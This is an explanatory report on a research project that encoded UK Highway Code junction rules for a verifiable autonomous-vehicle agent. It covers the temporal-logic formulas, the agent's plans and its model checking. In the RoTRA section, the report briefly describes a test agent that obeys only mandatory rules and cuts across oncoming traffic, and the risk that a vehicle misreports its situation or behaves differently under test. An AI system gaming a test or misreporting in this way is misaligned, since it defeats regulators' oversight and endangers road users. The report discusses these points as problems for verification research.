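# Louise Dennis and colleagues on encoding UK road junction rules in an autonomous vehicle agent

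## The project, the Highway Code and the tools

Between 2018 and 2021 the computer scientists Gleifer Vaz Alves, Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher built a software agent that decides when a simulated vehicle may enter a road junction. They took its rules from the Highway Code, the official UK guide to road use, and used two automatic tools to check whether the agent's decisions always followed the rules as programmed. They were investigating whether a vehicle can use road rules written for people, and whether anyone can check that it obeys them.

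Alves is a professor at the Federal University of Technology – Paraná in Brazil. Dennis is a Reader at the University of Manchester who works on automated reasoning. She helped develop Gwendolen, the agent's programming language, and one of the two checking tools. Fisher holds a Royal Academy of Engineering chair at Manchester and studies how to verify the decisions of autonomous systems.

The three published the work in stages. *Formalisation of the Rules of the Road*, a short paper for a July 2018 workshop in Oxford, began translating junction rules into logic. *Formalisation and Implementation of Road Junction Rules on an Autonomous Vehicle*, which they presented at a workshop in October 2019 and published in 2020, added a small formal language for the rules and a partial program for one of them. A June 2020 abstract, *First steps towards an Ethical Agent for checking decision and behaviour*,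 proposes another agent to advise the vehicle when following a rule would put someone at risk. The main results are in a June 2021 journal article, *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, in which the agent handles three rules and the authors verify 30 properties of its design and code. A later paper, *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions*, sets out a design for adding the advising agent to the 2021 system.

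They chose junctions because many crashes happen there. In US figures that Alves and colleagues took from a safety report by the self-driving company Waymo, 24% of vehicles were turning or crossing at an intersection just before the crash. Only rear-end collisions were more common, at 29%. They also saw a gap in the research. In 2017 the legal scholar Henry Prakken had analysed how autonomous vehicles might conform to traffic law, but the study was conceptual and included no program to verify.

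### The Highway Code and its junction rules

The Highway Code mixes law with advice, and each rule's wording shows which it is. A rule that uses MUST or MUST NOT restates a legal requirement, and a driver who disobeys it commits a criminal offence, according to the Code's *Introduction*. A rule that uses "should", or a plain "do" or "do not", is advice. Ignoring advice is not in itself illegal, but it can affect the outcome of a criminal or civil case, as the charity Cycling UK explains in *Changes to the Highway Code*. The Code covers England, Scotland and Wales, although the project's papers call it the UK Highway Code.

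Fourteen of the Highway Code's rules, numbered 170 to 183, deal with road junctions, including traffic lights, left and right turns, and box junctions. The finished agent implements only rules 170 to 172.

| Rule | Content as the project used it | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | Watch out for road users. Give way to pedestrians who have started to cross the road you are turning into. Look all around, and do not cross or join a road until there is a safe gap. | "Should" and "do not": advice |
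| 171 | At a junction with a Stop sign and a solid white line, stop behind the line. Wait for a safe gap before moving off. | MUST for stopping; the wait for a gap has no MUST |
| 172 | When emerging from a junction with broken white lines, give way to traffic on the main road. The approach may have a Give Way sign or a triangle on the road. | MUST for giving way |

A single rule can therefore contain both kinds of instruction. A driver who rolls over the line at a Stop sign directly breaks the law, which the driving-theory site Right Driver identifies as section 36 of the Road Traffic Act 1988. If the driver stops properly but then pulls out into too small a gap, they have ignored the second sentence of rule 171, and a court would have to find the offence in another law.

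The project's version of rule 170 is shorter than the official one. The text in the Highway Code's *Using the road*, which predates a revision of junction priorities in January 2022, opens with an instruction to take extra care at junctions. It also mentions long vehicles that may need the whole width of the road, horse riders who may take an unexpected line, and the need not to assume that a vehicle signalling left will turn. Alves, Dennis and Fisher left all of this out. They kept conditions that a program can store as true or false, such as whether somebody is crossing and whether a safe gap exists. Neither rule 170 nor rule 171 gives a figure for that gap in metres or seconds, so a human driver judges it by eye.

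### From the Highway Code to a digital one

Dennis and her colleagues use the term "Digital Highway Code" for a version of the road rules meant to work for autonomous vehicles. They took the idea from the Law Commission, the public body that reviews the law of England and Wales, which opened a consultation on automated vehicles in November 2018. The project was already under way, since the Oxford paper had appeared four months earlier, but the later papers took much of their agenda from the consultation.

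Alves and colleagues drew on the Commission's June 2019 summary of the responses. It covered how to turn "analogue" driving rules into digital ones, and a proposed forum to settle what phrases such as "take extra care" or "a safe gap large enough" should mean for a machine. The forum would also look for additions to the Code to cover conflicts that people now resolve between themselves, as when one driver waves another through. The summary also contains a warning that nobody can predict every future scenario, and that it is "not desirable nor realistic" to ask developers to fix a vehicle's behaviour in advance for each one.

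That warning limits what a project like this one could deliver, but does not rule it out. A junction with a sign, a line and a few road users is about the easiest case in the Code to encode, because the modeller can list the events that matter. Even a perfect encoding of all fourteen junction rules would cover only the situations the rules' writers had in mind, and the vehicle would still need some way to act in others.

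By 2021 the authors were describing a trade-off for regulators between changing the existing Code as little as possible and writing new rules with machines in mind. To find out how well the first option would work, Alves and colleagues asked whether a vehicle could use the three rules directly as written, how to assess its behaviour against them, and what guidelines might help. They also saw a practical use for the work. In Arizona an operator can be cited when its autonomous vehicle breaks traffic law, but to their knowledge PAS 1882, a British standard on data collection in vehicle trials, did not require any record of when and how a vehicle had applied a road rule.

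Before a self-driving vehicle can be put on British roads, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 now requires it to be capable of travelling autonomously "safely and legally". The Secretary of State for Transport must judge this with regard to a statement of safety principles, which is still a draft in December 2026. The Department for Transport proposed ten principles in June, in *Automated vehicles* (2026), and set the standard at that of careful and competent human drivers. Under the first, vehicles should use the road "in accordance with traffic laws and the Highway Code", which includes the Code's advice as well as its legal duties. The draft contains no machine-readable version of either. It also leaves out explainability, which the department thinks other parts of the regulatory framework can handle better. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to the law firm CMS in *UK Government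 consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that the final text would come before it in 2027. The lawyers Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted in June that no vehicle had yet been listed by the government as automated under the earlier 2018 Act.

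### The tools, on the example of a stop sign

When a car has stopped at a Stop sign, a pedestrian may be crossing the road in front of it while traffic passes on the main road. For situations like this, the project needed a program to decide when the car moves, a notation for what the rules require of it, and a way to compare the program's decisions with those requirements.

The program is a BDI agent, which the authors call the AV-agent. BDI stands for beliefs, desires and intentions, and the scheme goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human action. Inside a program the words have modest meanings. A belief is a stored statement about the surroundings, such as "a road user is crossing". A desire, or goal, is a state that the program could try to bring about, and an intention is one that it is now acting on. The programmer supplies a library of plans, each with a trigger,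 a guard and a body. Two simplified plans for the stop sign would look like this:

```
enter_junction : at_stop_line, road_user_crossing        <- wait
enter_junction : at_stop_line, no_road_user, safe_gap    <- enter
```

The trigger, before the colon, is the goal or new belief that makes the agent consider a plan. The guard is the set of beliefs that must hold for the plan to apply, and the body, after the arrow, lists the actions to carry out. While the pedestrian is on the road, only the waiting plan's guard holds, so the car waits. Once the pedestrian reaches the pavement and the traffic thins out, new input from the environment changes the agent's beliefs, the entering plan's guard becomes true, and the car moves off. The agent keeps its goal while the car waits because it is an "achieve" goal, which a Gwendolen agent drops only when it believes the desired state has been reached.

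Dennis and colleagues wrote the rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" for making exact statements about a sequence of moments. In one such sequence, a pedestrian is crossing at moment 0. At moment 1 the pedestrian has gone but the main road is busy. A safe gap opens at moment 2, and the car, stationary until then, enters at moment 3.

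| Operator | When it is true | Example, judged at moment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| always, □p | p holds now and at every later moment | □(crossing → ¬entering): true |
| eventually, ◇p | p holds now or at some later moment | ◇entering: true, because of moment 3 |
| next, ○p | p holds at the following moment | ○entering: false (it becomes true at moment 2) |
| until, p U q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every moment before that | stopped U safe gap: true |

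"Until" is stronger in LTL than in English. The formula "stopped U safe gap" is true only if a safe gap does arrive. If the main road never cleared, the formula would be false, even though a car that waited forever would have broken no rule. To forbid only moving off before a safe gap, the formula must also allow for an endless wait, for example with (stopped U safe gap) ∨ □stopped. An everyday sentence from the Highway Code doesn't specify which meaning is intended, so a translator has to choose.

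Running a program to check it against a formula tests only one sequence of events at a time. Suppose that at each moment a pedestrian may or may not be crossing and a safe gap may or may not exist. There are then four possibilities at each moment, and 4⁵, or 1,024, possible sequences over five moments. A tester who tries fifty of them and sees no fault still cannot be certain that the program satisfies the formula in the other 974, or when a sixth moment is added.

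A model checker covers every possible run of the model without working through the runs one by one. It starts from the initial state (where the car is, what the agent believes, who is crossing), follows every transition out of it, and does the same from each new state, keeping a record of the states it has already visited. If the number of states is finite, the search eventually ends. If some run violates the property being checked, the checker returns that run step by step as a counterexample, so the programmer can see what went wrong. If the search finds no violation, the property holds for every run of the model, whatever its length. This result does not cover events that the modeller left out, such as the arrival of a cyclist who appears in no state of the model.

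The project used two model checkers, UPPAAL and Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). Dennis and colleagues applied UPPAAL to their design. It checks timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks that limit when each transition may happen. AJPF checks the agent program itself. It extends an existing model checker for Java programs so that a property can refer to the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions as well as its actions. For instance, it can check whether the agent ever enters the junction while it believes that somebody is crossing.

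This access to beliefs is the main reason Alves and colleagues wrote the agent by hand instead of training a controller by machine learning. They wanted to avoid the "black box" problem, in which nobody can follow how a system arrives at its decisions. Fisher, in *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics*, similarly asked how people can trust such systems without knowing what they will choose and why. If the car in the example pulls out, an engineer can look up which plan the agent selected and which beliefs satisfied its guard, whereas a learned controller has no such plans or beliefs to look up. Alves and colleagues also argued that agent programs tend to be short, while the software in some vehicles had grown from ten million lines of code in 2010 to around 150 million in 2016. This argument seems weaker, because most of those lines have nothing to do with decisions at junctions and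 an agent would not replace them.

These inspectable reasons explain only the agent's decision. Alves and colleagues placed the agent in the vehicle's reasoning layer and left sensing, localisation and control outside their scope. If a camera system fails to detect the pedestrian, the agent will enter the junction with "no road user" among its beliefs. An engineer who reads the record afterwards will find the agent's actual reason for entering, but that reason will be a false belief.

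## Translating the junction rules into temporal logic

Turning a paragraph of the Highway Code into a formula first requires a fixed vocabulary. In their 2020 workshop paper, Alves and colleagues built one from an agent, objects and actions. The only agent is the autonomous vehicle (AV). The objects include places such as the junction (JC), moving things such as a road user (RU), fixed things such as signs and traffic lights, and a few abstractions such as the safe gap (SG), the blind spot and the possible collision. There are fourteen actions, such as watch, stop, give-way and enter. Each action takes objects in brackets, so watch(AV, JC, RU) means that the vehicle looks out for road users at the junction. A flag can record the current state, so cross(RU, JC) with the flag False means that nobody is crossing. "Exists" also counts as an action, so a formula can express that a safe gap exists.

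A short grammar gives every rule the same shape, "context → result". The context starts with "always" and lists one or more actions, joined by "and", "or" or "until". The result is one or two actions, with or without "eventually" in front.

### Rule 170, step by step

In 2020 Alves and colleagues worked from a shorter version of rule 170 than they later used, without the sentence that tells drivers to give way to pedestrians. With ¬ in place of the flag False, and brackets added to match their English explanation, their formula is:

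```
□(watch(AV,JC,RU) U (¬cross(RU,JC) ∧ exists(SG,JC))) → ◇enter(AV,JC)
```

Dennis and colleagues explain the formula as meaning that the car watches until nobody is crossing and there is a safe gap, and may enter at some time after that. They then turned the formula into plans for the agent by reading it from left to right. Each action becomes the body of a plan, and whatever the agent learns from that action becomes a guard on the next plan.

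| Part of the formula | What the agent must already believe | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| watch | nothing | looks for road users |
| ¬cross | it is at the junction | checks whether anyone is crossing |
| exists SG | it is at the junction and nobody is crossing | checks for a safe gap |
| enter | all of the above, and there is a safe gap | enters |

The Gwendolen program has a fifth plan, which makes the car wait, give way and check again when somebody is crossing. Nothing in the formula corresponds to this plan, so the programmers must have gone back to the English rule.

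### One object for many phrases

In the translation, the term "safe gap" (SG) covers most of what is vague in the junction rules. To keep the language simple, Alves and colleagues also used SG for any situation where the vehicle needs to take extra care, such as turning, crossing a box junction or waiting in a lane to turn.

The phrases that share this symbol mean different things. In the Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)*, a "safe gap" is a break in the traffic at a Stop sign (rule 171), a break on the far half of a dual carriageway (rule 173) or the distance to an oncoming vehicle when turning right (rule 180). Rule 170 has only "a gap large enough for you to do so safely", and the project added the word "safe" before "gap". "Take extra care" in rule 181 applies when two cars turn right in front of each other and one may hide a cyclist from the other's driver, so it concerns visibility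 rather than gaps. A program that stores this as "safe gap: yes" loses the reason for the care, because a road can look empty when something is blocking the view.

Even where the phrase does mean a gap, it matters that the rule doesn't give a size. Suppose a car needs five seconds to clear the main road. Traffic at 30 mph covers about 67 metres in that time and traffic at 60 mph about 134 metres, so 100 metres of clear road is enough in the first case and too little in the second. In the formula, SG is either true or false, and whoever writes the software that sets it decides how large a gap is enough. One manufacturer could choose three seconds and another eight, and both could prove that their cars obey the encoded rule. Elsewhere the Highway Code does give figures, such as at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph.

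Other everyday words cause the same trouble. In *Issues with Rules for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Botham and Ellims (2020) used the question "what is a 'lane'?" to show how hard it is to define a system's behaviour in terms a human would understand.

### The overlap of rules 175 and 176

Writing the rules formally also exposed a duplication, since Rules 175 and 176 both deal with traffic lights. Alves and colleagues concluded that a Digital Highway Code should combine them in one new rule because an agent's plans need consistent and unambiguous information. The paper does not include the combined rule.

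| Light | Rule 175 | Rule 176 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | MUST stop behind the line | MUST NOT move forward over the line |
| Amber | Go on only if over the line already, or so close that stopping might cause a collision | Not covered |
| Green | No duty to stop | Go only if there is room to clear the junction, or to take up a position to turn right |
| Not working | Not mentioned, but the duty to stop applies "unless the light is green" | Treat as an unmarked junction and proceed with great care |

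At a red light, forbidding the same thing twice makes no logical difference, but the overlap matters more for an agent that is supposed to record which rule it applied. The bottom row is a stronger reason to merge the rules. A dead light is not green, so a literal encoding of rule 175 would keep the car at the line until somebody repaired the signal. Human drivers don't notice this conflict with rule 176, which lets the car proceed.

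In 2021 Alves and colleagues expected the traffic-light rules to be easy to add by making the light a new object and its three colours new perceptions. That seems right for red and green, but the amber exception also depends on the car's speed, what is behind it and its distance from the stop line.

### Testing the formulas

The 2020 formula for rule 170 forbids very little. An implication is true whenever its right-hand side is true, so any car that enters the junction at some point satisfies the formula, even if it drives straight at a pedestrian. The 2021 article has new formulas for rules 170, 171 and 172. The tests below were made for this report and apply the standard definitions of the operators to the formulas as printed, but with shorter names.

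Rule 170 now has one formula for entering and one for giving way:

```
entering:    □((watch ∧ ¬crossing ∧ gap) → ((gap ∧ ¬crossing) U enter))
giving way:  □((watch ∧ crossing) → give_way)
```

A simpler candidate is □(enter → (gap ∧ ¬crossing)), which means "always, if the car enters, there is a safe gap and nobody is crossing". Four short scenarios show how it differs from the printed pair of formulas.

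| What happens | Within rule 170? | Printed pair | Simpler formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is crossing and there is no gap. The car looks, then enters. | No | satisfied | violated |
| Somebody is crossing. The car enters without ever looking. | No | satisfied | violated |
| The car looks and sees a gap, which closes before it can move. It waits for the next gap and enters. | Yes | violated | satisfied |
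| The car looks, the road stays empty, and the car never moves off. | Yes, if pointless | violated | satisfied |

The first failure comes from the direction of the implication arrow. The entering formula constrains the car only when there is a gap, and the giving-way formula only when somebody is crossing. If there is neither a gap nor a pedestrian, both conditions are false and the car may do anything. The second story fails because "watch" is part of the condition. Looking should itself be a duty, but here the other duties apply only if the car looks, so none of them apply to a car that never does.

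The third and fourth stories depend on the operator "until". Once the car has seen a gap, the formula requires the gap to stay open until the car enters. Drivers on the main road control whether it does, so the formula constrains the traffic, and a cautious car violates it when another driver closes the gap. LTL's "until" also rules out waiting forever, so a car that sees a gap must eventually enter.

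The simpler formula is not a full translation either, but it does forbid what the rule forbids. It leaves out looking, which a translator could add by putting "watch" next to "gap" on the right of the arrow. It also lets a car sit at the line forever, so requiring the car to move off when it can would take a second formula. ap12, a property that the authors later verified, correctly states the same condition in terms of the agent's beliefs.

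For rule 171 the printed formula is:

```
stop_sign → □(stop U (gap ∧ (gap U enter)))
```

Taken strictly, the "always" requires the car to enter the junction again and again, since the part in brackets must hold at every moment. Even if the formula was meant to cover a single passage, it is still faulty, because "stop until gap" requires no stopping if there is already a gap. A car that reaches a Stop sign on an empty road can roll across the line and satisfy the formula, although stopping is the one thing in rule 171 that carries a MUST.

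The formula for rule 172 goes wrong in its brackets:

```
printed:   □((on_road ∧ enter) ∧ ((broken_lines ∨ give_way_sign) → give_way))
intended:  □((on_road ∧ enter ∧ (broken_lines ∨ give_way_sign)) → give_way)
```

The printed formula means that the car is on the road and entering the junction at every moment, which is false of any car that waits for even one moment. The article's English explanation is conditional, saying that when the car enters and there is a sign or a broken line, it should give way. The second version matches that explanation and fits the 2020 pattern of context and result, so the error may just be a misplaced bracket. In that version the car still gives way at the same moment it enters, and the article does not define give_way precisely enough to settle whether that makes sense.

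LTL cannot express some of what the English rules contain. Alves and colleagues explain their entering formula with the words "may enter", but LTL has no operator for permission. A run either satisfies a formula or violates it. A translator can only approximate "may" by forbidding entry in the wrong conditions and leaving it open otherwise, as the simpler formula does. The formulas also drop the difference between MUST and "should", so the formula for rule 171 gives equal force to the legal duty to stop and the advice to wait for a gap. Preserving the difference requires either a label outside the formula, which the later program RoTRA attaches, or a deontic logic, which has operators for obligation and permission. Alves and colleagues knew of an encoding of overtaking rules from Queensland, Australia, that used a deontic logic.

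### The 2022 revision of rule 170

Rule 170 of the Highway Code changed seven months after the article came out. It had given priority only to pedestrians who had started to cross. On 29 January 2022 the government extended this to pedestrians waiting to cross, according to the Highway Code's *Updates*, which list no later change to the rule up to October 2025. The revised rule also covers the road the driver is turning out of. A new Rule H2, set out in the Department for Transport's *Alterations to The Highway Code* (2021), repeats the instruction with "should", so it is advice.

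In the project's encoding, a person standing at the kerb makes "crossing" false. With a gap in the traffic, the car may turn in front of them, and even the simpler formula allows it. The obvious repair is another condition:

```
□(enter → (gap ∧ ¬crossing ∧ ¬waiting))
```

The 2020 language needs a separate object for pedestrians to express this. It already has a "wait" action, and wait(RU, JC) is well formed, but RU stands for any road user, including another car. If the rule used RU, two automated cars facing each other across a junction would each detect a road user waiting, and neither would go. The language also needs to distinguish the road the car is leaving from the road it is joining, because the new priority applies only to drivers who are turning.

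Deciding when the condition is true is harder still. A camera can detect someone on the carriageway, but telling whether a person on the pavement is waiting to cross or for a bus requires a judgement about what they intend. The revision thus added a second vague term to a rule that already had one. The new Rule H3 also gave "safe gap" another meaning, a break in a flow of cyclists whom a turning driver would otherwise cut across.

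### Later encodings

Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, tried to give the safe gap some content. Their logic describes a snapshot of the road, divided into stretches of lane and segments of junction. It has symbols for the space that a car occupies, the space that it plans to use and the space that is free, and an operator ⌢ that places one stretch in front of another. For a car E, a safe gap at the junction ahead is:

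```
⟨(re(E) ∧ ¬cs) ⌢ (free ∧ ¬cs) ⌢ (free ∧ ℓ ≥ size(E) ∧ cs)⟩
```

Here re(E) is the space that E occupies, cs marks a segment inside the junction and ℓ is the length of a stretch. From left to right, the formula describes the car on a lane before the junction, free road in front of it, and then free space at least as long as the car inside the junction.

This specifies where the gap must be, which the LTL formulas never did. It does little to specify how large the gap must be, since any free five metres would do for a five-metre car, however fast the next vehicle is coming. A separate check covers approaching traffic by testing whether another road user occupies, or plans to use, any of the space that E needs. That check works if E knows the other road users' plans. Schwammberger and Alves compare such a plan to a turn signal, but under rule 170, drivers should not trust a turn signal.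 A year later, in *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification*, Alves and Schwammberger (2022) explained that they had deliberately left the gap's size abstract because it depends on the road surface, the weather and the brakes.

The spatial version handles some of the faults above better. For rule 171, the car slows to a standstill when a Stop sign is within a set distance, whether or not there is a gap. For rule 172, the car facing the Give Way sign loses priority and the car on the main road gains it, which gives "give way" a definite meaning. The model has no pavements, so Schwammberger and Alves treat anyone who is crossing or about to cross as a fixed object that blocks the whole width of the road. This is crude, but it happens to suit the 2022 revision because the car slows for pedestrians in either position.

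Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, encoded the junction rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can run as a program in the logic language Prolog. They wanted one text that both people and vehicles could use. In their version of rule 171, a vehicle approaching the sign should stop. Once next to the sign, it queries the program to check whether it "can" enter, meaning whether it has permission. This restores the unconditional stop and the word "may", both of which the LTL formula lost. Sartor and colleagues also separate the MUST rules, which they tie to offences, from those that describe a good driver. They do not resolve vague phrases such as "take extra care", for which they expect to need further rules that spell out common sense.

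People wrote all of these encodings by hand. Language models are now the most common tool for translating English into temporal logic, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026). In one of the best results, from *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), researchers checked the output by hand and found 94% to 99% of the formulas correct, depending on the success rate they had asked the system for. One common error was a well-formed proposition that made no sense. The inputs were instructions, though, and the person who gives an instruction can usually be asked what it means. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) translates traffic rules themselves, but into Prolog.

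Faithfulness is harder to measure for road rules because the examiner needs a correct formula for comparison. A model that translated rule 170 as □(enter → (gap ∧ ¬crossing)) would fail a test that used the 2021 formulas as its answer key.

### Whether a vehicle can use the rules directly

Alves and colleagues concluded that the three rules are detailed enough for a formal version that a vehicle can run, but that they still need some adaptation. The team removed ambiguity, used one term for similar ideas, and added time limits for looking and waiting that are not in the Highway Code. They limited their conclusion to these three rules, but expected the other eleven junction rules to be similar and to teach them little more about method.

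The first half of the verdict holds for the order of events. Stop, look, wait and go translate readily, and a careful logician could quickly repair the faults in the printed formulas. "Some adaptation" is too mild a description for the safe gap. The rule leaves the driver to decide what gap is safe, so a translator has to get the missing figure from somebody with the authority to set it.

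## The agent in simulation, and later agents that weigh the rules

The program avoids the main faults of the printed formulas for rules 170 and 171. The AV-agent always looks before it enters a junction, and it stops at a Stop sign even when the road is clear. Alves and colleagues published fourteen of its Gwendolen plans.

### The AV-agent's plans

| Stage | What triggers it | What the agent does |
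|---|---|---|
| Approach | the goal of being at the junction | moves up to the junction |
| Check the sign | arrival at the junction | reads the sign |
| Choose the rules | a Stop sign | records "stopped" and adopts the goal of entering under rules 170 and 171 |
| | a Give Way sign | records "given way" and "stopped" and adopts the goal of entering under rules 170 and 172 |
| Watch | either of those goals | looks for road users |
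| Wait | a road user in the way | records that the junction is busy, waits, looks again |
| Check for a gap | no road user in the way | records that the junction is free, checks for a safe gap |
| Check again | no safe gap | repeats the check |
| Enter | a safe gap and no road user | enters, then records that it has left the junction |

The agent stops at both Stop and Give Way signs, although rule 172 only requires a driver to give way at a Give Way sign. The extra stop probably comes from the project's earlier design in UPPAAL, in which every junction has a Stop sign, sometimes with a Give Way sign as well. Stopping at a Give Way sign breaks no rule, but when the road is clear it holds up the traffic behind, whose drivers may not expect it.

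"Stopped" and "given way" are beliefs that the agent adds to its store, and the plans contain no action for braking. In the simulation, the car stays where it is until the agent chooses to enter. The agent records that it has given way as soon as it reads the sign, before it checks for road users it should give way to, so an investigator relying on the agent's record would need to know how these beliefs are added.

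A more serious weakness is that once the agent has found the junction free, none of the published plans makes it look for road users again. If there is no safe gap, the agent repeats only the gap check, then enters the junction relying on its earlier belief that nobody is crossing. It would not notice a pedestrian who stepped out during the wait unless the environment supplied that information without a request. The UPPAAL design handles this better because the car returns to watching for road users when there is no safe gap.

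### Nine squares and twelve runs

The agent's world is a crossroads on a grid of nine squares. The article's list of limitations calls it a 9 × 9 grid, but the detailed description names only nine positions, which make a 3 × 3 grid:

| | Second coordinate 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First coordinate 0** | car's starting point | where the car watches | traffic sign |
| **1** | way out | middle of the junction | way out |
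| **2** | corner | way out | corner |

From the watching position, the car can move to the middle square and leave by any of the three exits. Alves and colleagues call these four squares "target spots", and a road user on one of them may be in the car's path. They call the starting point and the two empty corners "safe spots", because the car cannot reach them once it has arrived at the junction.

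When the agent checks the sign, the environment randomly returns either Stop or Give Way. It also decides at random whether the agent sees a road user and whether there is a safe gap. If the agent keeps looking, the junction eventually becomes free, and if it keeps checking for a gap, one eventually appears.

Alves and colleagues set up three scenarios and ran each of them four times. In the first, three road users occupy target spots. The second has one road user on a target spot, at (1,0), and two on safe spots, and in the third all three are on safe spots. The published log comes from a run of scenario 2:

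1. The car approaches the junction, and the agent reads a Stop sign. It selects rule 171 along with the general rule 170.
2. It watches square (1,0), where there is a road user, and waits.
3. It watches the same square repeatedly until the road user has gone.
4. It checks for a safe gap and finds none.
5. It repeats the check until there is a gap, and then enters.

The log records which rule the agent applied and when, information the authors found missing from the British standard on vehicle trials. However, the agent doesn't have to judge which rule to apply, because that depends only on the sign. It also doesn't have to work out where to look, because the squares to watch are specified in the set-up, whereas under rule 170 a driver should look all around.

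Alves and colleagues say they needed four runs per scenario to capture all the possible outcomes, but four runs can cover at most half of them. There are eight combinations, since there are two possible signs, the junction is busy or free at first, and a gap is present or absent at first. The model checker described in the next section makes up for this by exploring every random choice in scenario 2.

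The simulation leaves out most of driving. The car has no speed or trajectory, and the agent does nothing to avoid collisions. Other road users are the result of random choices rather than decisions of their own, so they cannot hesitate, wave the car through or speed up to close a gap. The runs are therefore evidence that the plans fire in the right order, but they don't test whether a car would cross a real junction safely.

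### RoTRA, an adviser for the whole Highway Code

The AV-agent's rules are built into its plans, so a different set of rules would need a different agent. In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) separated the rules from the agent. A vehicle sends their program, the Rules of the Road Advisor (RoTRA), a description of the situation and receives a list of actions, each labelled "must" or "should" to match the wording of the Highway Code. The vehicle then decides what to do. This separation would let manufacturers keep their driving software secret and let a car switch to another country's rules when it crossed a border.

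A description has three parts: a context, which is either "standard" or "emergency", a set of beliefs and a set of intentions. Each rule has the same three parts. Rule r applies in situation s when the contexts match and the car has reported everything that the rule mentions:

```
context(r) = context(s)
beliefs(r) ⊆ beliefs(s)
intentions(r) ⊆ intentions(s)
```

RoTRA collects the actions of every rule that passes this test. For example, if a car reports seriously reduced visibility, under rule 226 it must turn on its headlights and should turn on its fog lights. When visibility improves, a second part of the same rule requires the fog lights to be off.

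Collenette and colleagues analysed all 307 rules of the Highway Code by hand and wrote 313 rules in Prolog. The totals are close only by coincidence. The team left out rules that don't concern an autonomous car, such as the one against wearing tinted glasses in poor visibility, and split others into several parts. They kept duplicates so that a reader can compare the program with the official text. For example, the program includes both rule 226 and rule 236, which repeats the instruction about switching off fog lights. In 2020 the project's researchers had wanted to merge the overlapping rules on traffic lights.

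RoTRA does not check whether the actions it returns conflict. The authors expect a car to prefer a "must" to a "should" and to choose freely between two "shoulds". They offer no method for two conflicting "musts", but they think these rules are few enough for a person to check for consistency. The program also does not represent the order of authority they found implicit in the Code, where a police officer's directions override temporary signs, which override permanent ones. A query about a red light took about a thousandth of a second on a desktop computer, so speed is not an obstacle.

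The authors built a small "driving test" in another grid world to show how a regulator might use RoTRA. A "reactive" agent followed every recommendation. A second agent, called "morally bankrupt", followed only those labelled "must" and otherwise tried to finish as fast as possible.

| Situation | Agent that follows everything | Agent that follows only "must" |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | obeys the light | obeys the light |
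| Overtaking a slow vehicle | overtakes safely and returns to the left lane | overtakes safely but stays in the overtaking lane |
| Turning right | waits for oncoming traffic, then turns | turns in front of oncoming traffic |

Collenette and colleagues would pass only the first agent. They describe the second as driving legally in the strict sense while violating the more abstract ideas of safe and considerate driving. The claim that it drives legally is hard to reconcile with RoTRA's own output. In the fog-light example, the "must" actions include driving with care and attention and showing consideration for others, and an agent that cuts across oncoming traffic does neither. The second agent could not turn these broad duties into movements of the car, so in practice it obeyed only the specific "musts". The specific "should" rules spell out much of what careful driving means, so an agent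 that drops them loses some of its guidance on how to meet a legal duty.

This kind of test lets an examiner compare what a car did with what the rules recommended, without seeing the source code. Because the car reports its beliefs, the examiner can also distinguish a car that ignored a rule from one that misread the road. Three situations and two simple agents are enough to demonstrate the method but provide little evidence of how a commercial system would perform.

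Collenette and colleagues also assume that the car reports its situation truthfully and behaves the same way in tests as on the road. They cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a case where a manufacturer broke that assumption. Omitting information can also hide a violation, because a rule applies only if the car has reported all of the rule's conditions. A car that doesn't report poor visibility, for example, never receives the instruction to turn on its headlights, so its record shows no violation. A faulty sensor would have the same effect.

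Monitors outside the car offer a partial remedy. Sartor and colleagues, whose encoding of the junction rules appeared in the previous section, simulated three roads with two intersections, one with a traffic light and the other with Stop signs. Vehicles query the program to check whether they may act, while monitoring agents watch them and log possible violations. Validator agents then decide whether a violation deserves a penalty or falls under an exception. The monitors can catch a misbehaving car whatever it reports, but the later legal reasoning still uses information from that car, and the system assumes that the car's sensor readings are correct.

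### When to break a rule

Collenette and colleagues read the Highway Code as allowing drivers to set aside nearly all of its rules when there is an overriding ethical reason. RoTRA leaves that decision to the vehicle. In their June 2020 abstract, Alves and colleagues had already proposed a second agent to help with it. This "ethical agent" would watch the road and the AV-agent, and advise the AV-agent under four laws:

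1. The AV-agent takes no action that it believes may harm a road user.
2. It follows the junction rules unless they conflict with the first law.
3. It obeys the ethical agent unless an order conflicts with the first two laws.
4. The ethical agent must warn the human in the vehicle when every available action breaks one of the first three laws.

The laws imitate Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. The authors use them to rank the parties' authority, not as a theory of ethics.

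In Alves and colleagues' first scenario, the light is green, the car should cross to avoid blocking traffic, and a distracted pedestrian is on the crossing. The ethical agent suggests braking, and the car stops. They present this as a justified departure from the rules, but it is a weak example because a green light permits a driver to go without requiring them to drive at somebody in the road. The first law would also have stopped the car without the ethical agent's advice. *Ethics of automated vehicles* discusses harder cases, speeding and mounting the pavement, where a car might reduce the danger by breaking the rules.

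The second scenario adds a queue of cars close behind, travelling at almost the speed limit. Braking risks a rear collision, and driving on risks hitting the pedestrian. The ethical agent has no harmless action to suggest, so the fourth law applies and it orders the AV-agent to return control to the human.

Alves and colleagues base the handover on the German ethics code for automated driving, which the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) drew up for the federal transport minister. In their summary, nobody can program a choice between human lives in a way that is beyond ethical question, and technology cannot replace a responsible driver's judgement. They conclude that the person in the car should make the decision.

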